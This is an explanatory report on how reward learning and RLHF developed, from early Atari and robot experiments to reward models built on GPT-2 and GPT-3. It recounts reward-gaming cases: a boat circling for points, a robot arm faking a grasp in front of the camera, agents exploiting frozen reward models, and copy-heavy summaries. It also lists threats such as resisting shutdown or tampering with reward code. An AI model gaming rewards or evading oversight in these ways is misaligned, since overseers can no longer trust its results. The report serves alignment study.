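# How alignment researchers reinterpreted reward learning once reward models were built on pretrained language models

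## What is a reward model, and how is one built on a language model?

A reward model is a neural network that scores behaviors or texts. Engineers train it until its scores agree with people's judgments of which of two behaviors or texts is better. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) presented this method as a research direction for AI alignment, the problem of getting artificial agents to behave as their users intend. Five years later, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) described it as the usual way to steer a language model, but a cumbersome one, and proposed a simplification. Between the two papers, reward models had changed from small networks that started with random weights to large ones already trained on a great deal of human writing.

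Alignment researchers still disagree about how that change affected the original idea. The terminology has also shifted. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) use "alignment" and "post-training" interchangeably to mean any optimization of a trained language model toward specific capabilities.

### Policies, rewards and the trouble with writing a reward by hand

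Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training then makes the actions that led to high total reward more probable. The policy is the function that maps observations to probabilities of actions, nowadays a neural network. In a video game, the observations are images of the screen and the actions are button presses.

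Sun and van der Schaar describe how a language model fits the same framework. The observation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the environment only appends that token to the text. The policy is the model's probability distribution over next tokens. Unlike a game, which comes with a score, this setup has no ready-made reward, because no program can measure whether a summary is fair to the article it summarizes.

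A score can also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route. According to the text reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the researchers had assumed that the points would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* reports that the trained boat ignored the track and went round in circles collecting powerups. The agent got a high score without any malfunction, because the score was a poor proxy for finishing the race.

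For many tasks, researchers don't have even a bad score to start from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to write the reward for either task as a function of a robot's sensor readings, yet people recognize a scrambled egg when they see one. A person could in principle give the rewards directly, but reinforcement learning systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score. Researchers can instead collect a modest number of human judgments, fit a function that reproduces them, and use reinforcement learning to maximize that function.

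### From comparisons to a number

The judgments are usually comparisons. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first asked people to rate texts from 1 to 10. But good labelers used the scale differently from one another, scores could cluster around 7 and 8, and ratings drifted during training as labelers got used to the model's changing output. Asking which text is best avoids most of these problems.

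But reinforcement learning needs a number, and a comparison is only a choice. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the two. It supposes that each option has a hidden score r, and that the difference between two scores fixes how often people choose one over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

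The function σ turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1, with equal scores giving 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

To fit the scores, engineers show the network both options and penalize it according to how improbable it made the human's actual choice:

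loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the network gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The predicted probability that a labeler picks A is σ(1), about 0.73. If the labeler picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the labeler picks B, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31. Training pushes on the gap between the scores in proportion to the probability the network gave the answer the labeler didn't pick, which is 0.27 if the labeler picks A and 0.73 if the labeler picks B.

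Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same result, because only the difference between the scores matters. A learned reward therefore has no natural zero, and engineers pick one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, shifted the scores so that answers written by its labelers averaged 0.

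Predicting a probability suits the data because people disagree. The labelers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. People also make mistakes, even on easy cases. Plain Bradley-Terry does not allow for this, because its predicted error rate falls toward zero as the gap between scores grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random.

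Labelers can also compare more than two answers at a time. Ziegler and colleagues had them choose the best of four, with a loss that reduces to the one above when there are only two. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine answers and then used every pair in the ranking, so a labeler who ranked nine answers produced 36 comparisons after reading the prompt once.

### Two ways to build the network

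The same mathematics applies whatever kind of network produces the score. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used small networks. The one for simulated robots had two layers of 64 units each. The one for Atari games took four stacked screen images of 84 by 84 pixels and passed them through four small convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns in an image, then through a layer of 64 units to a single output. At those sizes, each network had well under a million weights. All the weights started as random numbers and changed in training. The comparisons were the only source of information about what the human wanted, so before the first one the network had no basis for ranking a backflip above a fall.

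The construction on a language model goes like this:

1. Pretrain a transformer, the layered architecture of current language models, to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Ziegler and colleagues took a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million weights in 36 layers. At each position in a text, the last layer of this network produces a hidden state, a list of 1,280 numbers that represents the text up to that point. A final "unembedding" layer converts the hidden state into a probability for each of 50,257 possible next tokens.
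2. Optionally, fine-tune that model on examples of good output. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts.
3. Copy the network, take off the unembedding layer and put a reward head in its place. The head multiplies each number in the last hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Out comes one number where there used to be 50,257.
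4. Train the whole thing on human comparisons, with the same loss as before.

Only the head is new, and its weights start out random. In the GPT-2 model it has about 1,280 weights, or roughly one in 600,000 of the model's weights. The layers beneath it come from pretraining. Step 4 then adjusts the head and the pretrained layers together. Ziegler and colleagues used a low learning rate and went through the comparisons only once, to avoid overfitting to so little human data.

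Researchers started from a language model because a reward model for text has to understand language. A few thousand comparisons are too few to teach a network English, but they may be enough for the much smaller task of teaching a network that already represents English which features of a text people prefer. The reward model therefore draws on two sources of information, the pretraining text and the comparisons, and the comparisons are much the smaller by volume.

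Although the head is small, Stiennon and colleagues found that its random starting values affected the results, as did the order of the data. They therefore trained each reward model three to ten times and kept the one that did best on held-out comparisons.

### Training the policy against the score

After building the reward model, engineers train the policy, which starts as another copy of the language model. The reward model and the policy stay separate networks. Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to use one network for both but gave up, because they had at most 60,000 labeled samples for the reward model and two million training episodes for the policy. This procedure of fitting a reward model to human comparisons and then using it to train a policy is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

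Maximizing the score alone is risky. The reward model has seen only the sort of text that earlier models and people wrote, and its scores for anything very different are extrapolation. So the standard objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − λ·KL(π, π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the policy, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model the policy started from. E is the average over prompts and the policy's own answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy shifts probability onto answers that the reference model would rarely give. The weight λ sets how much reward is needed to offset a given divergence.

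Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its output close to the data the reward model was trained on. In the earlier experiments on style, Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, since they asked labelers only about style.

This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ)

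The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Take a prompt with three possible answers:

| Answer | π_ref | Reward | Best π at λ = 1 | Best π at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

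At λ = 1 the products are 0.60 × 1 = 0.60, 0.30 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.10 × 7.39 = 0.74. They sum to 2.15, and dividing each by that sum gives the fourth column. Answer B gets the highest probability even though C has the higher reward, because the reference model gave C a probability of only 0.10. Halving λ puts C ahead of B. The policy at λ = 1 scores higher on the penalized objective (0.77) than either the unchanged reference model (0.50) or a policy that always answers C (2 − 2.30 = −0.30).

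If the reference model gave some answer a probability of zero, no finite reward could raise that probability above zero. Pretraining therefore affects RLHF through both the reward model's inherited layers and the reference model, π_ref.

In practice, nobody can compute this solution directly, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text. Engineers instead approximate it with a reinforcement learning algorithm, which was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) in all the language-model work above. Ziegler and colleagues tested how close this comes to the optimum, using a known artificial reward for which they could estimate the optimum. They found a significant gap after two million sampled continuations, but longer training closed most of it. Rafailov and colleagues instead rearranged the formula to calculate an implicit reward from the ratio of two models' probabilities, so they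 didn't need a separate reward model.

In this report, λ is the coefficient that multiplies the penalty, so a larger λ holds the policy closer to where it started. Most of these papers write β for this coefficient. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) also uses β but multiplies the penalty by 1/β, so its solution contains exp(β·r) and a large β means a weak penalty.

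### Understanding, specifying and caring

Understanding human values, specifying them and caring about them are different things that are easy to confuse. A system understands human values to the extent that it can predict what people would approve of. Value specification means producing an explicit, usable function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad. A reward model is a limited attempt at such a function. Ouyang and colleagues say that theirs captures the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and no broader notion of human values. A system cares about human values if it acts in order to bring about what people value. It can understand them without caring about them. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should not make them itself. Ziegler and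 colleagues report a starker case, in which a code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty during a run where they had told labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. The model still wrote fluently, but it soon produced only sexually explicit text, even from innocent prompts.

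## What was reward learning meant to achieve before language models?

The people who built these early reward models at OpenAI and DeepMind thought of them as safety research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had listed five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Two of them, side effects and reward hacking (collecting reward in ways the designers didn't intend, as the CoastRunners boat did), come from giving a system the wrong objective. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both worked on that paper, then looked for a way to stop writing objectives by hand because, as OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explained, a simple proxy for a complex goal, or a small mistake in specifying the complex goal, can lead to undesirable and even dangerous behavior.

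In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and his coauthors also hoped that, in the long run, learning a task from people's preferences would become no harder than learning it from a programmed reward, so that powerful systems could serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

In slides from January of that year, Christiano (2017) wrote a few lines of mock Python that import reinforcement learning from a module named "capabilities", then define a function named "hopefully_aligned_agent" that takes an expert as its input. So he treated reinforcement learning as something other people would supply. On the same slide, he described the key challenge as producing the reward function.

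### Learning from pairs of clips

The 2017 experiments ran three processes at the same time. The policy acted in a game or simulation and trained on the reward that the reward model currently predicted. Software cut one- to two-second clips from the policy's behavior and showed them in pairs to a person, who could pick one, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". The reward model trained on the person's answers so far, except for the "can't tell" pairs, which the software discarded. Contractors were given a short description of the task and told to pick the clip "in which better things happen". They took three to five seconds per pair.

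The reward model scores a clip by giving each time step a number and adding the numbers up. The difference between the two clips' sums then goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. An Atari clip had 25 steps, and the label didn't show which of them mattered, so the network had to learn that from many comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues trained three such networks from scratch, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalized outputs. To choose which pairs the person would compare, the software drew ten times as many candidates as it needed and selected those on which the networks' predictions varied most. The researchers admit this method was crude, and it made performance worse on some tasks.

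"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" blacked out the score on the Atari screen so that the agent had to learn the goal from the person alone. It also stopped episodes from ending early when a robot fell over or a player died, because an early ending gives away information about the task.

| Task | Human comparisons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Close to agents trained on the true reward |
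| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, but often short of the true reward |
| Backflip (Hopper robot) | about 900 | Flips, lands upright and repeats |
| Moving on one leg (Half-Cheetah robot) | 800 | Moves forward on one leg |
| Keeping level with other cars (Enduro) | about 1,300 | Stays almost exactly level for much of the time |

The eight robot tasks and the seven Atari games come with a programmed reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to grade it. On the game Q\*bert, agents trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human comparisons did better than agents trained on the real score with a similar algorithm. An agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely earns points, but the labelers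 rewarded any progress toward passing one.

But a reward model is unnecessary for a game that already keeps score. The backflip, the one-legged walk and driving level with other cars are closer to the stated purpose, but the evidence for them is weaker because the researchers supplied the comparisons themselves and judged the results by watching. The backflip could also be specified by hand. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward function that produced a much less elegant flip. The learned version took less than an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated experience for the policy.

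The main result was probably how little the human feedback cost. The researchers estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. A person had to look at less than 1% of what the agent did.

### Where the learned rewards went wrong

The agents did badly when Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. As a policy changes, it reaches situations that the early clips didn't contain, and the reward model captures only part of the true reward. On Pong this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, and played the same rally over and over. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the policy trains.

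Continued feedback doesn't help if the person giving it is wrong. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. A more accurate reward model would not have prevented this, because the mistake was in the human judgments. The researchers fixed that case by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

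In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) examined such failures more closely on nine Atari games. Their main addition to the method was demonstrations. Comparisons yield only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human time, and in a hard game an agent that explores at random may never do anything worth comparing. So they first trained the policy to imitate a few episodes by an expert player, then continued with up to 6,800 comparisons per run. In most runs a program replaced the human and chose the clip with the higher game score. Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation on seven of the nine games and surpassed the human demonstrator on two, Pong and Enduro.

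They then took the reward model from the best finished run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. This gave no significant improvement on any game, though a fully trained reward model might be expected to make learning easier. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse. It found loopholes in the reward model, so its predicted reward rose dramatically while its game score fell. Training a policy against a reward model to the point where the learned score keeps rising but true quality falls is called reward overoptimization.

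Ibarz and colleagues saw agents persistently exploit the reward model only when it was frozen. When labeling continues during training, the exploit shows up in the clips and the annotator can mark it down. They took this as a sign that online feedback effectively prevents reward hacking in Atari games. It's less clear how far this generalizes, since annotators can only mark down behavior they recognize as bad, and a program with access to the true score did most of the annotation here.

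People did clearly worse than the program on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. This was partly because they mislabeled at a rate of 5 to 10%, which hurt mainly in Montezuma's Revenge. They also tried to help the agent. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which the game score doesn't penalize, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favored hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and then making an easy hit on the restart.

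### The agent alignment problem

In November 2018 Leike and colleagues turned this line of experiments into a general research agenda called reward modeling. Their version of the alignment problem, the agent alignment problem, involves only one agent and one user. They left out the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow and how to trade off different people's preferences.

Their approach separates what to achieve, which the reward model learns, from how to achieve it, which the policy learns. The user judges outcomes, and the reinforcement learning algorithm works out which actions led to the good ones. This lets the agent find solutions that the user would never have thought of, such as Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo. The separation should also make agents easier to check. Leike and colleagues argue that people who understand the reward function know what the agent is optimizing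 for, and therefore whether its intentions match the user's.

They wanted a solution with three properties:

- **Scalable.** It should keep working for agents with superhuman performance in many domains. Anything that stops working as agents improve is a stopgap.
- **Economical.** Aligned agents should cost no more and perform no worse than others, or people will have a reason to build unaligned ones.
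- **Pragmatic.** It doesn't have to solve every safety problem. It has to give enough trust to say confidently that new systems are more aligned than current ones.

One of the agenda's two assumptions is that a system can learn user intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues point out that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning had done well with other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, given enough labels. Their direct evidence, from the Atari experiments, was weaker. The learned reward tracked the true one well in Beamrider, Hero and Q\*bert, but poorly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge.

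The other assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. Without this assumption, reward modeling could not train agents to do things their users can't do themselves. In mathematics, for example, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, since judging whether "yes" is correct takes as much work as answering. Leike and colleagues think the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation.

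### A one-stop solution, but not a plan

Leike and colleagues seem ambivalent about how much reward modeling would achieve. They describe it as "a one-stop solution for this entire class of safety problems", referring to design specification problems, in which the agent's incentives conflict with the user's objectives. Their examples include agents that resist being switched off, cause irreversible side effects, cheat when unsupervised, escape the environment meant to contain them, or create other unaligned agents. But near the start of the same paper, they warn that the agenda "should not be understood as a plan that, when executed, achieves agent alignment".

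To argue for the ambitious claim, let H be the set of all histories of behavior that avoid all these problems. If H isn't empty, define a reward function that gives reward every few steps if and only if the history so far belongs to H. An optimal policy for this reward function will stay within H, so some reward function solves all the problems together.

The proof shows only that a correct reward function exists. H already contains the whole answer, and the proof gives no way to find it. Leike and colleagues then list the conditions that would have to hold in practice: a reward model with enough capacity, a feasible amount of data, correct generalization, and a policy close enough to the optimum. The "one-stop" claim therefore depends on the assumption that user intentions are learnable, and the disclaimer concerns whether the conditions hold. The two passages are consistent, but a reader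 who remembers only one of them will misunderstand the agenda.

They name five challenges, any of which could stop reward modeling from scaling:

- **Amount of feedback.** People may not be able to afford enough labels.
- **Feedback distribution.** The reward model has to be accurate in situations the agent has never visited.
- **Reward hacking.** The agent may game a flaw in the reward model, or tamper with the feedback, the code or the memory that produces the reward.
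- **Unacceptable outcomes.** Some mistakes are too costly to make even once, so the agent must learn about them without trying them.
- **Reward-result gap.** The agent may fail to pursue even a correct reward, for example because it explored too little.

Leike and colleagues write that one of the biggest open questions, and possibly the approach's greatest weakness, is whether better reward models can overcome reward gaming in practice. The reward-result gap is a different problem. Even if a reward model specified perfectly what the user wants, the policy could still act on something else, which undercuts the argument that understanding the reward function is enough to know what the agent is pursuing.

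### Help with judging

Reward modeling as described so far works only for tasks that a person can judge, so it falls well short of superhuman performance in many domains. Leike and colleagues therefore proposed recursive reward modeling, in which agents trained on easier tasks help the user evaluate an agent trained on a harder one.

Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Judging each draft would mean reading a whole book, which is too slow and expensive for a training signal. So the user first trains an assistant, with ordinary reward modeling, to summarize the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks covers one aspect of the book and requires writing much less text than a novel. The novelist agent then writes a draft, the assistant reports on it, and the user judges the draft using the assistant's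 reports. Those judgments train the novelist's reward model. In general, agent A_(k−1) helps evaluate agent A_k, and the user's share of the evaluation shrinks as k grows.

If the reports leave out some aspect of the book, the novelist may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. Mistakes by the assistant could also grow at each level, which Leike and colleagues list as an important open question. They suggest that if the errors stay bounded, one could argue by induction that the whole hierarchy is aligned, by showing that each step preserves alignment. Training a good summarizer of novels also requires somebody to know whether its summaries are accurate, a difficulty the example doesn't address.

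Christiano's slides already describe a similar loop, in which an expert trains a weak agent, the two think longer together to find better decisions, and the process repeats. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a related method, debate, in 2018. Two agents argue over a question in short statements, and a person reads the transcript and picks the agent that contributed the most true and useful statements. The method rests on the assumption that telling the truth is easier than lying. In the first experiments, which used images of handwritten digits, debate improved the accuracy of a judge that could see only a few pixels. Researchers now call such proposals scalable oversight, meaning methods that help humans judge work they couldn't judge unaided.

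In *New safety research agenda*, Vika (2018) announced the DeepMind paper on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers. In the comments, Wei Dai, a longtime contributor, asked whether the paper's agenda was a subset of Christiano's, since Christiano had already proposed applying reward modeling recursively. Dai was glad that those ideas would get more resources, but disappointed that DeepMind now looked unlikely to produce a more promising approach, or even an uncorrelated one.

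Leike answered that he wasn't entirely sure. While developing its own idea, his team had understood Christiano's "amplification" to mean something quite different. The term now seemed to him to cover debate, recursive reward modeling and even AlphaGo, and he couldn't see what it left out.

Christiano replied with a narrower definition of iterated amplification. The amplification step makes an agent more capable, usually by splitting a task into pieces and calling the agent on each piece. The distillation step uses the resulting slow, strong system to train a fast agent. The output of each step becomes the input of the other. If both steps preserve alignment, and the amplified system is always smart enough to supervise the agent it trains, the final agent should be aligned. Christiano expected almost all the difficulty to lie in one of the two steps. He wrote that recursive reward modeling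 fits this framework, though he understood that the DeepMind team had arrived at it mostly independently. Debate doesn't obviously fit, but he and Irving thought that either both debate and amplification would work or neither would. The agendas therefore differed in origin and detail but shared much of their risk, which supports Dai's worry about correlation.

Dai also objected to the paper's framing of the problem, arguing that human judgment is reliable only in a narrow range of circumstances and that a very capable agent might change its user's surroundings until that judgment no longer works. Leike agreed that this was important but put it outside the paper's scope, because he considered aligning a single agent to a single user the hardest technical part. Dai didn't accept the division. If a user's values give sensible answers in familiar situations and nearly random ones elsewhere, an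 agent that optimizes those values far outside the familiar range is "aligned" by a naive definition, and many people would find that unacceptable. This seems to me a valid criticism of the definition, but it doesn't make the single-user problem a bad place to start.

Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, doubted that recursive reward modeling was very recursive, since summarizing a plot is a different kind of task from writing a novel. The method also needs tasks that finish quickly, and an agent that teaches mathematics to children would take days or months to produce any outcome to evaluate. He read the agenda as a narrow one that learns rewards for particular tasks rather than the "true human utility function". He also questioned using a reward function at all. If agents could work with natural language, he suspected he would not want to translate the language into a reward function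 and then optimize it.

### What existing text might contribute

Leike and colleagues suggested using the large, readily available volume of video and prose that people had already produced. They noted that it contains a lot of useful information about human intentions, though most of it lacks the annotations needed for reward labels. They proposed using it for unsupervised learning, with "unsupervised pretraining" as an example, or paying people to annotate it. They estimated that annotating about 500,000 hours of movies would cost roughly $50 million, assuming ten hours of work per hour of film and $10 per hour of work.

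Using existing data is one of ten approaches the paper suggests, and it gets one short paragraph. The paper's chart of which approach addresses which challenge shows existing data helping only with the amount of feedback, not with reward hacking or the reward-result gap.

They discuss natural language separately. Users could give feedback in words, and some system would translate it into the format the reward model needs. A reward model that represents situations in language might also generalize better, and in ways people can predict more easily. They add that its internal representations probably wouldn't match short phrases by default and would need to be trained to do so.

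They come closest to later thinking when they discuss how much feedback reward modeling needs. They write that alignment might be easier for agents that have already learned to do broad real-world tasks well, if those tasks require concepts close to the ones users want to teach, such as fairness, cooperation and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think). Explaining a reward using concepts the agent already has could take much less effort than teaching those concepts from scratch. They are conjecturing about agents that learn concepts by acting in the world, and they don't mention models that predict text. In the next paragraph, they warn that agents without human inductive biases may solve tasks in surprising or undesirable ways.

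*Unsupervised learning and AI control*, an essay on Arbital, a site that hosted writing about AI alignment, recommends tackling the control problem with reinforcement learning. It advises against assuming that progress in unsupervised learning, which it takes to include efficient prediction, will make the problem much easier. On this view, researchers may assume that they can train systems to do well at tasks where they can give feedback, but should avoid strong assumptions about the systems' internal representations.

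The one relevant experiment from these years was small and discouraging. Ibarz and colleagues noticed that their reward model had to learn visual features from scratch, so they tried building it with parts of a network already trained on CIFAR, a collection of small labeled photographs. The reward model then needed slightly fewer comparisons on a few games, and they listed the attempt among their unsuccessful ideas. But photographs of animals and vehicles look little like an Atari screen, and they contain almost no information about what a player is trying to do.

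## How did reward models move onto pretrained language models?

Christiano wanted to try reward learning on language almost as soon as the 2017 experiments had worked. In mid-2017 he built a prototype with Alec Radford, later the first author of the GPT-2 paper. It used LSTMs, an older kind of language model that reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it. Christiano later said the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. He had planned to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018 and a first prototype of amplification by the end of 2018, and he estimates that both dates were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

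Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time. He planned to start with human feedback and then go beyond it with debate, and he was more convinced than Christiano that language models were the most important domain to study. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune them. The team had to build its own infrastructure for large models while colleagues were still developing GPT-2. It published its first results in September 2019.

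Alignment researchers became interested in language because of their plans for scalable oversight. In debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling, a person and a model have to exchange information about the work under review, and Ziegler and colleagues wrote that "natural language is how humans communicate complex ideas". They called their experiments a step toward those methods, for which language models were not yet ready. They also gave a reason unrelated to safety. Supervised training alone can't correct the mistakes a model makes when it continues its own text, and the automatic scores then in use were poor substitutes for human judgment. ROUGE, for example, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. The researchers wrote that the work was important for both capability and safety.

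### Five thousand choices for a writing style

The first two tasks were about style. The policy received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a collection of books and wrote 24 more. Labelers picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. After training on 5,000 choices, the policy was preferred to the original GPT-2 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 10,000 or 20,000 choices gave no better results, and performance dropped only with fewer than 5,000.

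For comparison, Ziegler and colleagues trained another policy using an existing classifier, which predicted whether an Amazon review was positive, as the reward model. Labelers preferred the policy trained on human choices in 77% of contexts. The review classifier evidently wasn't a good measure of whether a passage of fiction was happy, and a fairly small amount of human labeling produced a better one.

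The 2017 experiments also needed about 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game, but the network in those experiments started with no knowledge. The pretrained network may already have represented most of what the labelers were judging. The researchers cite a 2017 result by Radford and others, who found that a model trained only to generate text could learn to classify sentiment from very few labeled examples.

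Earlier work had also found that people must keep giving feedback while the policy trains. On the style tasks, labelers could judge only the original model's text, before training began, and the policy did as well as one whose output they had judged throughout. The KL penalty probably explains some of this difference, because it kept the policy close to the kind of text that labelers had already seen.

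### Summaries that copied their source

For summarization, a harder task, Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and on Reddit posts whose writers had added their own summary under "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Labeling continued during training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting from the original GPT-2 with a new reward head. They then asked labelers to compare the finished policy's summaries with several alternatives.

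| Alternative | Policy preferred, Reddit | Policy preferred, news |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The policy beat human writers 96% of the time but lost to a summary made of the post's first three sentences, so it had probably not learned to summarize. The researchers found that it copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, and they called such models "smart copiers".

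Copying helps accuracy, because a sentence lifted from an article is usually still true. The researchers checked 30 of the copying model's summaries from each source and judged 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate. For the model fine-tuned on human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped people's names. The researchers had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying, so the training reinforced accuracy.

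This doesn't explain why labelers also preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. When choosing among four options, where guessing would give 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the labelers only about 40% of the time. OpenAI conceded in its announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), that the labelers' preferences "did not always match our own". The simulated robot that held its hand between the camera and the object had exploited the same kind of weakness two years earlier. In both cases the problem lay in the human judgments, which the reward model may have fitted quite well.

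The policy opened its summary with the first three words of a Reddit post 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a greeting or a filler word such as "hi" or "okay". The original GPT-2 also skipped these openings, before any human feedback, so the researchers could not claim that their reward model had learned anything subtler than a preference for copying. Most of the evidence from this period has the same problem, since a skill in the finished system may come from the human comparisons or from pretraining.

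The researchers blamed the quality of the data, and the live labeling in particular. By the time they identified a careless labeler, they might already have trained the reward model on that person's choices. A bug in any part of the system stopped all of it. They recommended working in batches instead, by collecting comparisons, fitting the reward model, training the policy against the frozen reward model, and then collecting new comparisons on the new policy's output.

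### Closer supervision of the labelers

Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. The team's next paper, by Stiennon and colleagues, collected human feedback in batches and covered only summarization. It used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights. Each reward model started as a pretrained network fine-tuned to imitate Reddit users' summaries, with a randomly initialized reward head added.

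The researchers put much more effort into training and managing the labelers. They compared summaries themselves before writing the instructions. New labelers went through paid training on shared examples that showed which summary the researchers had picked and why. Before reading the original post, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that nobody would notice after reading the post. Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers dismissed the weakest ones. On a sample of choices between two summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

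Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons in this way, only slightly more than the 60,000 collected the year before, but the results were much better. Judges preferred the summaries of the policy with 1.3 billion weights to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from length, since the policies had learned to write longer summaries than people did. With length controlled for, judges still preferred the summaries of the policy with 6.7 billion weights to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. This larger policy also wrote good summaries of news articles, on which it had received no feedback.

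The comparison with the larger model is the paper's best-known result, but the two methods did not cost the same. The money spent on labelers' time could instead have paid for a large set of carefully written summaries for a model to imitate. The researchers say this would have been a fair baseline but they couldn't afford it. The experiment therefore shows that a small model trained with feedback beat a larger one trained to imitate ordinary Reddit users, but not how much of the gain came from learning a reward and how much from having good data.

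They also tested what the reward model had learned:

- They swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it described the wrong person as doing something. The larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time, and the smaller one 92.9%.
- Labelers made minimal edits to improve summaries. The larger reward model preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people 84.1%.
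- When the improving edit made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people.

Noticing who did what to whom requires understanding language, which a model seems unlikely to learn from scratch from 65,000 choices between summaries. The preference for length is a flaw that the comparisons introduced or at least failed to remove. Both reward models could also be optimized too far. The team found that strong optimization against an earlier version eventually produced summaries that people liked less the higher the model scored them.

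The team trained reward models with between 160 million and 13 billion weights on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on unseen choices by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the network raised it by about 1.8 points. Researchers with a fixed budget for labelers could therefore improve accuracy by using a larger pretrained network, and laboratories were going to build larger networks anyway.

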